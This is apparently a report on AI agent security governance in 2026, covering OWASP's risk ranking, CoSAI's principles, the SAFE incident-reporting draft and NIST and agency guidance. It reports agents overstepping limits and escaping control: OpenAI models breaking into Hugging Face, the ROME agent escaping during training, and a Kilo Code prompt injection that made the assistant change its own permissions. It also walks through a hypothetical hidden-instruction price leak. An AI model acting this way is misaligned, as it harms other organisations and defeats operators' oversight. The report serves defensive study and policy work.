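OWASP's ranking method is clearer for its older list, the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. That list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act through tools. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the older list on 3 August 2026.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them, or 86%, to sort them by risk. The final ranking combined the two sources:

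score = 0.75 × practitioners' vote + 0.25 × incident record

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of incidents couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The table uses the ranks in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
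| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Prompt injection came first even though it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Averaging rank positions probably wouldn't have produced this result. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry on which votes and incidents fully agree, which suggests that it came second on both, for an average of 2. With votes weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, prompt injection would average at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, placing it below sensitive information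 disclosure.

The project may instead have averaged more detailed figures, such as each risk's share of the votes and of the incidents. Prompt injection would then stay ahead of disclosure only if its lead in vote share was more than a third as large as its deficit in incident share.

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to security teams' efforts to prevent them. This is plausible, but the number could also be low because victims don't report attacks or because attackers prefer easier methods. Databases may also record the result of an attack rather than its cause. EchoLeak involved both prompt injection and data disclosure, so a classifier could reasonably label it as either. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, most published defences failed against determined attackers, which also makes it hard to credit defences with the whole effect.

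Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident record. Its final position, seventh, therefore depends largely on the weights. If the project had given incidents half the weight instead of a quarter, misinformation would probably have ranked higher.

### What the rise of excessive agency shows

Excessive agency means an application has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so a mistaken or manipulated output can cause damage. The purchasing agent would have this problem if it could change contracts as well as read them. The entry rose from sixth to third in 2026. Invicti calls this the biggest climb on the list, but unbounded consumption rose four places.

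Expert judgement and the incident record both supported the rise of excessive agency. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, said the two agreed most clearly on this risk. Their agreement is better evidence than a vote alone, because practitioners might be worried about whatever the industry is discussing that year.

The new rank still doesn't show that a typical agent became more dangerous. Companies were using many more agents in 2026, so incidents would have become more common even if the risk from each agent had stayed the same. If there were 100 incidents among 10,000 agents one year and 300 among 60,000 the next, incidents would have tripled while the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%.

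OWASP also changed its method between editions, and some of the changes in rank may come from its first use of incident data. Ranks are also relative. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry's scope. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because others had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe.

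Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to treating agency as the problem. He argues that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. This might justify giving more freedom to an agent that maintains software, but it hardly justifies letting a purchasing agent rewrite contracts.

The ranking is more useful for deciding what to examine than for dividing a security budget. A company whose agent can only look up contracts, for example, may have little excessive agency to remove, wherever that risk ranks. The list's general advice is to assume the model will sometimes be fooled and to use the system around it to limit the damage, which is close to David C's view of prompt injection. Wilson's recommendations in *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) include read-only tools, access limited to the user's own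 rights, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

OWASP gives more detailed design advice in a separate guide for people who build and defend agents. The second edition, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, was published on 10 November 2026. It covers system design, identity, supply chains, runtime protection and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. OWASP has also accepted a donated document on enforcing rules at runtime, called the Agent Control Standard. The name doesn't make it a formal standard, because the project's governance rules contain no procedure for approving one.

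### Who decides at CoSAI

CoSAI started in July 2024 as an Open Project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. Its technical work falls into four workstreams:

- security of the AI software supply chain
- preparing defenders for changes in cyber security
- governance of AI security risks
- secure design of agentic systems.

The Project Governing Board sets the overall agenda and creates workstreams. Its co-chairs come from Google and Cisco. The Technical Steering Committee, with co-chairs from Anthropic and IBM, oversees the workstreams and votes on their finished documents. OASIS lets the governing board of an Open Project decide whether to submit its work for approval as a standard.

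Technical participation is free, so the engineer could join workstream meetings, report a problem or submit text without her employer paying. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), the steering committee's co-chairs, stress that contributors don't need a corporate sponsor.

Sponsors have much more influence over approval. Each founding or premier sponsor can choose one member of the steering committee. The governing board appoints the non-sponsor members, at most one per workstream. OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) lists 11 premier sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. If all 11 took their seats alongside four non-sponsor members, they would hold 11 of 15 votes, not counting seats for any other founding sponsors.

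The rules limit the power of individual companies. No company can have more than one voting seat on the steering committee, and the committee must choose its representative on the governing board from the non-sponsor members. A member who misses two meetings in a row without notice or a substitute loses the right to vote until they or their substitute attend two in a row.

A document that CoSAI wanted OASIS to approve as a specification would need more agreement than CoSAI's principles and white papers do. OASIS's *Special Majority* rule, as written for its technical committees, requires at least two-thirds of voting members to vote yes and no more than a quarter to vote no. In a group of 20, a vote of 14 to 6 would fail because 30% voted no, but 14 to 5 with one abstention would pass.

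Membership of these groups overlaps. CoSAI reported in 2026 that OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance had joined its steering committee. Matt Saner of Amazon served on CoSAI's governing board and reviewed OWASP's list for agents. HiddenLayer, Lasso Security, Palo Alto Networks and Snyk were among OWASP's first project sponsors and also sponsored CoSAI. Such links help the groups avoid contradictory advice. But when OWASP and CoSAI recommend the same control, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

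### CoSAI's three principles for agents

CoSAI's steering committee approved the *Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems* on 14 July 2025, and OASIS announced them three days later. The document names no individual authors and gives no vote count, although the committee keeps minutes in a public repository. CoSAI (2025) sets out three principles:

1. Agentic systems are human-governed and accountable. People keep meaningful control and share clearly defined responsibilities. Oversight depends on risk, and the agent's authority has limits that match the risk its principals are willing to accept.
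2. Agentic systems are bounded and resilient. Each agent has only the access its purpose requires, with both ordinary security controls and defences specific to AI. The organisation keeps checking that the agent serves its purpose and decides in advance how it should fail.
3. Agentic systems are transparent and verifiable. The organisation checks where models and other components came from, records the agent's inputs, plans, decisions, communications and outputs, and can monitor it in real time or investigate it afterwards.

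For the purchasing agent, the second principle supports the $10,000 payment limit and read-only access to contracts. But it doesn't determine how high the limit should be, or whether the agent should make payments at all. Two companies could follow the principles sincerely and make opposite decisions. The principles also cover only cyber security, so a company would need other guidance on matters such as whether its agent treats suppliers fairly.

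The guidance may be this general partly because the groups' members have to agree on it. Srinivasan and Rao argue that CoSAI's work carries weight because competing AI companies rarely agree on security. They also acknowledge that the coalition's guidance on AI coding assistants is "principled rather than prescriptive". A stricter rule would be easier to audit, but it might be harder to approve because it could require some members to redesign their products.

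CoSAI's workstreams can make the principles more specific. Srinivasan and Rao describe a flaw in the coding assistant Kilo Code that an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in an ordinary text file. When the assistant read the file, it changed its own settings to allow previously blocked commands, then added malicious code to the project without asking the user. To prevent this, the agentic workstream says that natural-language instructions must not be able to change an agent's permissions. An auditor can test this by planting such an instruction and checking whether the settings change.

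### Guidance and specifications from other groups

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body known for guidance on cloud computing, released *Secure Agentic System Design* (2025) two weeks after CoSAI approved its principles. The guide is for system architects, security staff and technical decision-makers. Like CoSAI's principles, it advises people who design agents, but it is organised around the traits of different systems.

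The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the Linux Foundation, works on the security of open-source software, which includes the official kits for building MCP servers. OpenSSF separates control of money from technical work more clearly than CoSAI does. Its *Organizational Structure Overview* assigns the budget and legal matters to a governing board, and technical projects to a Technical Advisory Council that generally holds open meetings.

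Unlike OWASP's lists and CoSAI's principles, the specifications that the Appia Foundation aims to produce are meant for assessors to test against. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Appia on 17 June 2026 under its Joint Development Foundation, which provides legal and organisational support for writing specifications. The 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. The announcement does not describe any voting rules.

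Appia plans two layers of specifications for AI in general, not just agents. One will contain requirements and guidance, and the other will help assessors decide whether a system meets them. Together, they could turn a rule that untrusted text must not determine who gets paid into a test with specified invoices and a clear pass mark. This example is hypothetical because Appia launched with a white paper and a plan, not finished specifications.

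Companies could also reuse evidence. If a model's developer had shown that the model met the relevant requirements, a vendor that built an agent on it could pass this evidence to the manufacturing company instead of repeating the tests. This could save a lot of work. Some members also have a commercial interest in its success. Armilla AI's chief executive, for example, expects shared criteria to make AI systems easier to insure.

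Reuse works best for properties that don't change when somebody adds other parts. A signature can show that the vendor received the same model file that the developer tested. Evidence that the model resisted prompt injection in the developer's tests transfers less well, because the vendor may add a payment tool, long-term memory and access to emails from strangers. The manufacturer would still need someone to test the complete agent.

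## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its draft rules for reporting incidents

The Open Secure AI Alliance is younger than OWASP's and CoSAI's agent projects, and its members have agreed on much less. NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Eight days after the launch, some members published draft rules under which companies would report such incidents confidentially and learn from one another's failures. The draft, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is a request for comments, so nobody has to follow it yet.

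### From NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation

NVIDIA wanted to coordinate work on better security tools for open-source projects, and its first partners in the alliance included Microsoft, Cisco, Adobe and the Linux Foundation. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* links the alliance's launch to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that performed nearly as well as the best models available. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

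The Open Secure AI Alliance promotes open models as well as security, arguing that defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run on infrastructure they control. Red Hat, a member that sells open-source software, makes the same argument, citing an incident that proprietary models caused and open-weight models helped to resolve. The description fits the break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff used a model on their own computers after commercial models refused to help.

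Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to join because he was worried about people using open-weight models as weapons. He called for mandatory safety testing of all models instead. Hugging Face's experience supports the alliance's claim that open models help defenders, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern about what attackers could do with them.

The SAFE draft appeared on 4 August, as the Black Hat security conference opened in Las Vegas. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the companies that drafted it. By then, the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA, with Amazon and Visa among the newest.

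On 2 September, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which until then had only been a partner. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, joined at about the same time. In a press release on 14 September, the Linux Foundation (2026) described the alliance's purpose as building a shared, open "defense stack".

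### What the move answered

Critics at the launch, among them the Cloud Security Alliance, objected that the new group had no charter or board and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. The Cloud Security Alliance is also a consortium that publishes guidance on agents, so it competes with the new group for members' time and influence. That is a reason to check its objections, which is easy to do, but not to dismiss them.

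A charter would set out who votes, on what, and how the group settles disagreements. CoSAI's published rules, for example, let an outsider work out how many votes its sponsors could hold. Outsiders couldn't do this for the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch, so they couldn't tell whether NVIDIA made the final decisions.

The move answered part of this criticism. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) quotes the foundation's promise of neutral governance, and a competitor of NVIDIA may find it easier to contribute code to a project that NVIDIA doesn't host. But neutral hosting doesn't settle how the alliance makes decisions. In early September, the alliance's website explained how to join and listed SAFE as its current request for comments, but it showed no board or voting rules.

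That same week, on 3 September, NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* puts the expected closing in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve the deal. NVIDIA and Hugging Face are two of the five companies named as drafters of SAFE, so the deal makes NVIDIA's influence a more pressing question. A limit on votes per company, like CoSAI's, would keep NVIDIA from gaining a second vote through the purchase.

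The move did not resolve the criticism about membership, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside the alliance when it changed hosts. They don't seem to object to the Linux Foundation itself, which lists both of them, along with Google and NVIDIA, as participants in Akrites. That project runs a shared team and a single procedure for fixing and disclosing flaws in important open-source software. Amodei's stated objection was to open-weight models, which the change of host does not address.

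The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic matters more for SAFE than it would for a list of threats, because their models caused most of the known break-ins in 2026 by agents that were being tested. Hugging Face, which is a member, could report what OpenAI's agents did on its servers, but only OpenAI had the transcripts that showed why the agents went there.

### Members' software and agreed guidance

NVIDIA's August announcement describes SAFE and lists many software tools from individual members. Microsoft offers RAMPART, which turns real incidents and the findings of hired attackers into tests that run whenever developers change their software. Red Hat founded asago, which maps an organisation's requirements, including any drawn from NIST or OWASP, to limits on what its agents may do. Uber released parts of ADR, a system it uses on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day to reconstruct the chain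 from a prompt to a tool call to its outcome.

A system like ADR, for instance, might help the manufacturing company by showing which email led its purchasing agent to make a payment. But each member chose its own contribution, and the announcement describes no common test that the software had to pass. Some of the contributions, such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise's work on SPIFFE, also began years before the alliance.

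A vendor that advertises software from the alliance is therefore telling the buyer where some of the code came from. The buyer still has to find out what the code does and how far to trust it. NVIDIA, for example, warns developers in its documentation not to rely on the checks in its NOOA framework to contain hostile code. SAFE is the closest the alliance has to common guidance, and it is a proposal from only some of the members.

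### What SAFE members would have to report

Model developers, companies that deploy agents, their business customers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could all join SAFE. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Joining would be voluntary, but members would then agree to report an incident if an AI system:

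- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. The rules would apply equally to open and proprietary models.

The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would have to report an incident even if its agent had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic could have included its models' statements to that effect as an explanation, but it would still have had to file a report. Members would therefore not have to determine what a model had understood before deciding whether to report.

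The third kind of event is unusual to include because it can become reportable before anyone has confirmed damage. This gives the operator a reason to stop an agent as soon as a doubt arises. However, reporting depends on someone admitting to the doubt, and an operator who never looks at the agent's work won't suspect anything.

The three categories leave out a good deal of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real harm or could have done so. A false invoice that costs the manufacturing company $6,200 is clearly an incident by that definition. It may not be one under SAFE, because the purchasing agent paid from its own company's account, entered nobody else's system and gave away no secrets. An exchange that received no reports of such payments would underestimate fraud, which is the danger most people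 would think of first for an agent that pays bills.

### Evidence and the flight recorder

After a reportable event, members would have to preserve detailed records, which TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* groups into nine categories. The records include prompts, traces of the agent's steps, tool calls, logs, configurations, the versions of the model and its safeguards, outside components, identities and credentials, human approvals, and a full timeline. TinyFish argues that such a list also determines which incidents an institution recognizes, since the institution can't detect an event that leaves none of these records.

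A case from the Chinese company Alibaba shows how such records can be used. According to a reader's comment by Justin Philip Flores on the website CircleID, a cloud firewall caught an agent called ROME escaping during training. The team first assumed this was an ordinary security incident. It traced the activity to its own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The public learned of this from an anecdote in a much longer research paper, which the press did not report on for months.

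Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told Axios that the harness is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. The comparison is useful but overstates what the harness can see, since its records would not have shown the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added to emails.

SAFE's reviews would cover the agent and its safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. One proposed question is whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner undermined a control the member relied on. Anthropic would have had to answer yes, because one partner built all four exercises in which its models reached real systems.

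For events of that kind, the draft gives examples of what SAFE might recommend:

- block all outgoing connections except those that somebody has approved
- keep a list of permitted targets
- have someone independent check the isolation
- monitor the agent's actions as they happen
- stop the agent automatically if its permitted scope is unclear.

None of these is new to security teams, but SAFE could add evidence of how often each was missing or failed. OWASP had little such evidence about prompt injection for its 2026 ranking.

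### A price leak under the draft rules

Suppose the manufacturing company and the vendor of its purchasing agent have both joined SAFE. As in the price leak described earlier, packaging supplier A uses a hidden instruction to make the agent email A the prices of competitors B and C. An employee finds the email and confirms the leak at 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 March 2027. This is a breach of confidential information, so the company has to report it.

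The table gives the deadlines, assuming that the clock starts when the employee confirms the leak.

| Deadline | Duty under the draft | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations | Tell B and C that A has their prices |
| 72 hours: Sunday 7 March, 10 a.m. | Notify customers of a credible data exposure | The vendor warns any customers whose data the same weakness exposed |
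| Four business days: Wednesday 10 March | Send a first confidential report to SAFE | The company describes the email, the tool calls and the agent's permissions |
| 30 days: Saturday 3 April | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | The company decides with its lawyers what it can say |
| 90 days: Wednesday 2 June | Report on repairs | The company explains how it now limits the agent's emails |

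The draft rules set the vaguest deadline for telling the people with the most to lose. The 72-hour limit doesn't clearly protect B and C, because they are suppliers rather than customers. If all three are bidding for a new order that Friday, A could undercut both before they hear anything. An auditor could easily check a limit of 24 hours for every affected organisation, but would struggle to decide whether a call the following Tuesday was "as soon as possible".

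The company should record which credential the agent used, and what rights it gave the agent, before revoking it. The company also has to remove B's and C's prices from the evidence it files.

The public report is the easiest duty to avoid. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft makes it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". If the company is considering suing supplier A, its lawyers will probably advise it to publish nothing, and the draft seems to allow that.

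The four-day report is likely to be more useful. If several members reported similar leaks, SAFE could look for a control that they all had or all lacked. It might then publish a test in which a supplier's reply contains a hidden instruction, or a machine-readable rule that blocks any email to one supplier that uses information from another's contract. The draft provides for both kinds of output, along with detection rules, sample configurations and advice on responding to incidents. A company that had never had such a leak could run the test on its own agent the same day.

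### How aviation does it

The drafters modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA runs for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. NASA began collecting reports in the 1970s and has received roughly 2 million, according to the security company Mitiga.

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, gives an example of how this kind of reporting works. Accascina once clipped the corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear, and he heard it as clearance to enter. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have killed someone on a busier day. He reported it because the report went to NASA, which could not punish him, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could.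 Filing promptly also gave him limited immunity for an unintentional violation.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots and controllers | Member organisations |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, a public body that neither regulates nor sells flights | A neutral exchange built around its members |
| Anonymity | NASA removes identities before a report enters the database | Confidential reports, but affected organisations learn of the event and a public report may follow |
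| Immunity | Limited, for unintentional violations | None |
| What the public gets | A searchable database and a regular bulletin | Recommendations and some findings, subject to safety |

Anonymity is harder to provide for companies than for pilots. Thousands of pilots could have misheard a controller in California, so removing the name and flight number from a report hides the pilot well. If a report describes 700 agents attacking a platform for AI models, people in the industry will know whose agents they were. SAFE's duty to notify affected organisations makes anonymity even harder, but it would be hard to defend dropping that duty just to protect the company that reported the incident.

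Pilots can also report without their employer's permission. Under SAFE, the member organisation files the report, so an engineer who notices a near miss would first have to persuade a manager, and perhaps a lawyer, that it counts. OpenAI's early warning in May 2026 never reached the people inside the company who needed it, and a duty to report to outsiders would not by itself have fixed that. A confidential channel for individual employees would come closer to the aviation model.

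The two systems also cover different kinds of incidents. US aviation rules exclude accidents and crimes from ASRS's protections, so ASRS deals mostly with mistakes that did no damage. Two of SAFE's three reportable events involve a real intrusion or breach of confidential information. These are closer to aviation accidents, which separate investigators handle with the help of flight recorders. Boitano's account of SAFE merges incident reporting with accident investigation. There may be good reasons for one body to do both jobs, but pilots' willingness to report near misses is only partial evidence that companies would report break-ins.

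Accascina accepts the comparison with aviation but sees no equivalent of NASA in the draft. He wants public-interest institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without giving them a veto or access to confidential reports. He contributed to the 1998 US government paper that led to ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet names and addresses, and recalls that ICANN took until 2016 to win broad international legitimacy. He thinks SAFE could avoid a similar delay by adding a paragraph to the draft.

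He also proposes that, by default, reports stay confidential and the lessons from them become public. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. This is more precise than the draft's "when appropriate". It would also help developers outside the alliance, who will otherwise keep making mistakes that members already understand.

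### Reporting without a safe harbour

SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which is a legal rule that protects people from penalties or lawsuits if they meet its conditions. In the price leak, suppliers B and C could try to use the manufacturing company's own report as evidence against it. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* describes this lack of protection as a basic weakness, because people need to feel free to tell the truth if they are to report a failure honestly.

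The drafters could not have fixed this alone. An industry group can have its members promise not to use one another's reports in court, but the promise would not bind regulators, customers or suppliers outside the group. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it would otherwise be the one punishing them. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, and it can promise little more than that.

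The alliance replies that security teams already share information about threats and will do the same here. "There's been very little pushback", Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios, adding that people wanted to take part. The reply has some merit, since companies do exchange details of malware and attackers' addresses, often within hours and mostly without immunity.

But those exchanges usually describe what somebody else did, whereas a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else, which is much riskier to put in writing. Soriano was also speaking within days of the draft's publication, about people who were already interested, and companies tend to consult lawyers later. The number of reports that members filed about incidents nobody else had noticed would be better evidence.

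Flores doubts that there will be many. He points out that immunity gives pilots a reason to report, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer the same to AI companies after a summer in which agents escaped. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft stray into the wrong airspace whether or not the pilot admits it, while nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its agents. Accascina called this a very good point and answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record where there is none.

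Companies may have other reasons to report. A victim may discover the intrusion anyway, as Hugging Face did five days before OpenAI came forward, and a company that has already reported it will look better than one that hasn't. Large customers could also require SAFE membership in their contracts. Neither reason applies to a near miss inside a company's own test environment, which has no victim and which customers don't see. SAFE gives companies the least reason to disclose these near misses, although aviation has learned the most from events of this kind.

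Existing legal duties leave gaps that a voluntary system could fill. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials judged the break-in at Hugging Face to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. If agents broke into another company's systems, the incident would plainly be reportable under SAFE, whatever the damage.

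The US government does not yet have an alternative to SAFE ready. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which presented the findings in November, still listed the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work.

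## How governments and standards bodies write guidance

Governments and standards bodies write guidance on agents in three ways. Security agencies write joint advice and publish it when they agree. A public institute such as NIST asks outsiders for comments and publishes drafts before it settles on a final text. A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approves a text only after its members reach formal agreement. An engineer who wants a rule that an agent must never send money to an account number it found in an email could try all three, but her chances of changing the text would differ greatly between them.

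### Joint advice from six agencies

Six agencies from five countries that have shared intelligence for decades published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Australia's ASD probably led the work, since it is listed first among the authors and the US notice, reposted by Security on Screen as *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*, says the NSA "joined" it. In the guidance, the agencies don't name individual authors or explain how long they took, whom they consulted or how they settled disagreements.

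CISA (2026) invited feedback through an anonymous survey on the day of publication. The engineer could propose her rule there, but the text was already out, and CISA did not promise to publish or answer the responses. This procedure suits urgent warnings and lets agencies draw on intelligence they couldn't discuss in public.

Each agency can also publish its own edition of the guidance, and the wording differs between editions. The NSA published it as an information sheet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) followed on 21 July. The Canadian edition recommends adopting agents "cautiously", while ASD's says "with security in mind". It also describes agents as relying on a large language model, while ASD's edition allows for other AI models. These differences are small, but a contract that refers to the guidance should name the edition.

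The agencies wrote for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. They arranged their advice by stage so readers can find the part that applies to them.

| Stage | Main readers | An example of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself |
| Develop | Developers and vendors | Describe tools in a standard format, without persuasive language |
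| Deploy | Vendors and operators | Start with limited access and extend it in phases |
| Operate | Vendors and operators | Interrupt tasks that run for too long |

The manufacturing company operates its purchasing agent but did not build it, so the last two stages concern it most. It can use the first two to come up with questions for the vendor.

For threat modelling, ASD and its partners refer readers to OWASP's generative AI project and to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. They warn that such frameworks focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks that affect only agents. Their example is OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, though their further reading includes the newer list for agents. The official advice therefore relies partly on work by volunteers and vendors.

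The guidance ends with tasks for researchers and security staff. One is to analyse the whole system, not just its parts, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, then look for commands that could cause them, including correct commands given at the wrong time. For example, the purchasing agent's payment tool and contract lookup could both work correctly, but the company could still lose money if the agent paid before looking up the contract.

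In September 2026, ASD supplemented the joint text with its own guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. It announced the guidance in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. A single agency can respond to new products without waiting for five partners to agree, but its advice has less influence abroad.

### What NIST asked and what it heard

NIST's CAISI gave the public 60 days to answer its January 2026 request for information. CAISI wrote that responses might inform its evaluations, measurement methods and technical guidelines, but it did not commit to adopting any of them. The engineer could have submitted her rule and the reasons for it without needing an employer or paying a membership fee.

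*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary by the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, counts more than 80 substantive comments. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Several respondents, including CrowdStrike and the AI company Perplexity, wanted at least one layer of ordinary software outside the model to enforce limits. This fits the results of prompt injection tests, in which determined attackers defeated most defences that relied on a model or a filter.

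Trade associations asked for guidance that is voluntary and not too prescriptive. One of them, TechNet, called for a "collaborative, iterative approach" with practical guidance and real-world testing, Cybersecurity Dive reported. ACT, which represents app developers, warned NIST not to assume everyone has the resources of a giant cloud provider. Rules written on that assumption could shut small developers out of the market.

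The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, was less confident in existing controls. Its *Agent Security RFI* argues that organisations must now trust an agent's judgement as well as its execution, and that the field lacks mature frameworks for this. The disagreement with Amazon and Microsoft is narrower than it seems, because existing controls cover who may use the payment system, for instance, but offer little help in deciding whether a model should choose which invoices to pay.

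Many respondents recommended something close to what they sell. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Cognition, which makes coding agents, preferred virtual machines to containers because containers share a kernel. Cognition's technical point is sound, and the others may be right too, but the number of companies that recommend a control doesn't measure how well it works.

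Riggs and colleagues report that respondents also told NIST they wanted government advice on implementation, help with sharing information, and support for standards. Anthropic and Microsoft made a more specific request, arguing that US definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using legitimate access.

### A new definition of an incident

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published such a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyber-security incident. The comments may have influenced this definition, but so may the break-in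 at Hugging Face, which happened between the consultation and publication.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If hidden text in an email makes the purchasing agent pay a fraudster, the agencies treat the payment as instructed and do not count it as a control incident. They do count cases where the agent gets around its payment limit without such text. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as one possible form of control incident.

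Investigators must therefore find out why the agent acted before they can classify the event, which could take days. The Open Secure AI Alliance's draft rules avoid this problem by making intent irrelevant. The two texts can also classify the same event differently. The alliance's members would have to report the leak of competitors' prices, but the leak would not count as a control incident because a supplier's hidden instruction caused it. Anyone who combined statistics from both systems would need to allow for the difference.

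### What NIST had produced by December 2026

NIST (2026) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols but sets no requirements itself. NIST planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what holds back adoption in particular sectors. It is also researching how agents prove their identity and developing security evaluations that could help customers compare products.

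The work on identity started on 5 February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol among the candidate standards. The project would also track where prompts and data came from, so that systems could consider their origin when deciding what an agent may do.

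The first version of the project would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would leave out Reece's main concern, which is requests between organisations with no prior agreement.

NIST followed the paper with a series of blog posts. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), appeared on 27 August and drew on comments on the concept paper. In it, NIST argues that many of the problems with agents' access are decades old and that developers should build on existing identity standards. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, had told CAISI much the same. It thought the most pressing threat was people sharing their own credentials with agents, not a new technical exploit. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

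Progress on control overlays has been slower. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes them as fully specified sets of controls. For example, NIST's general catalogue already includes least privilege, but an overlay for agents could require each agent to have its own identity and access tokens that expire within minutes, which an auditor could check.

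NIST published the concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025 and opened a Slack channel where anyone could discuss them with its staff. In January 2026 it released an outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). More than 14 months after the concept paper, NIST had no draft of an agent overlay, although respondents had asked for agent-specific overlays or profiles more than almost anything else.

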